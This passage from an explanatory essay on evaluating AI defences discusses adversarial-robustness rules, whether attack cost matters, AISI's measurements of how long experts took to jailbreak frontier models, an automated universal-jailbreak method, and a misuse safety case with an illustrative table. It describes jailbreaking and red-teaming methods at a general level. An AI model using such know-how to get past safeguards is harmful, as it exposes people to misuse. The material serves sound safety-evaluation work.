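Finally, the designers should release their code and the exact trained model they tested, preferably with a one-line command that runs the whole defence on an input. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences, only four of which had complete public code at the time. They spent five times longer rebuilding the defences than attacking them. Without public code, fewer people will try to break a defence, so its survival will be weaker evidence that it is robust.

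Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their rules as a test that a defence can pass. A useless defence could satisfy every rule, and some of the strongest defences, including Mądry and colleagues', fail at least one. The rules also don't require evaluators to estimate their attack's power against this type of defence, although the check on deliberately vulnerable models comes close.

### Does it matter how much an attack costs?

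Athalye and colleagues say it is "not meaningful" to limit an attacker's computation artificially, for example to fewer than several thousand steps. They consider two defences equally robust if finding an adversarial example takes one second against one and ten seconds against the other. Carlini and colleagues likewise tell evaluators to imagine an "infinitely thorough" attacker who works for as long as necessary. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

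This follows from the definition of robust accuracy, which does not depend on how long it takes to find an adversarial example. It is also a sensible precaution, because a small limit would have ruled out the attack that broke k-Winners-Take-All.

Developers of language models often aim instead to make misuse difficult enough that most people give up, even if an expert could eventually succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests. If AISI reported only whether it had broken the safeguards, all these systems would look the same.

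AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, therefore reports how long its experts needed to break each system. It compares two systems released six months apart, both tested on requests for help with biological misuse. The experts broke the earlier system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed a new jailbreak and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to break the later one. That difference matters for someone without expert skills, though AISI selected the two systems, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. It found much less progress in other areas, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

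According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the same red team, a group that simulates attackers, later got hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The two tests used different kinds of requests, so this result does not show that safeguards got slightly worse between them.

The hours must be linked to the risk of harm to be useful in deciding whether to release a model. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each member obtains over time. The developer adds time for obstacles tested separately, such as account bans, and uses the result in a model of how long people will keep trying and how likely they are to succeed.

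To use invented numbers, suppose a harmful project takes a novice 300 hours without an AI assistant and 100 hours with one that answers everything. Of 1,000 people who might attempt it, 200 would spend 100 hours, 60 would spend 150, and 20 would spend 300.

| Situation | Hours needed | People who would finish |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 | 20 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 100 | 200 |
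| Safeguards that take 50 hours to evade | 150 | 60 |
| Safeguards that take 250 hours to evade | 350, so novices do without the assistant | 20 |

In this example, safeguards that take a novice 250 hours to evade prevent all the extra harm, even if an expert could break them. They would still prevent most of it if evading them took the novice 50 hours.

However, the hours come from an attack, so they have the same weakness as a robustness score. A red team that succeeds in seven hours has shown that seven hours is enough, but a better attacker might need only one. Clymer and colleagues assume that red-team members are highly motivated, have at least as many resources as novice attackers, and are more capable on average. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of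 them, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. It says that linking the difficulty of an attack to overall risk still needs more research.

The effort needed to break a system can also fall suddenly once an attack becomes public, which is why AISI needed only 10 minutes to break the earlier system. Automation can also reduce the expert time needed. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue after release. Their hypothetical developer pays people who report jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them, and updates the safeguards every 24 hours.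 It must also forecast the risk at least a month ahead, so that it has time to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the risk becomes too high.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on the attacker, and a novice's lack of skill, money or patience can be a real limit. But the developer has to state such limits in the threat model and claim only that the safeguards make misuse harder. A report that experts took seven hours to break the safeguards should also say what they knew beforehand, which tools they used and what counted as success, because changing any of these could cut the time to ten minutes.
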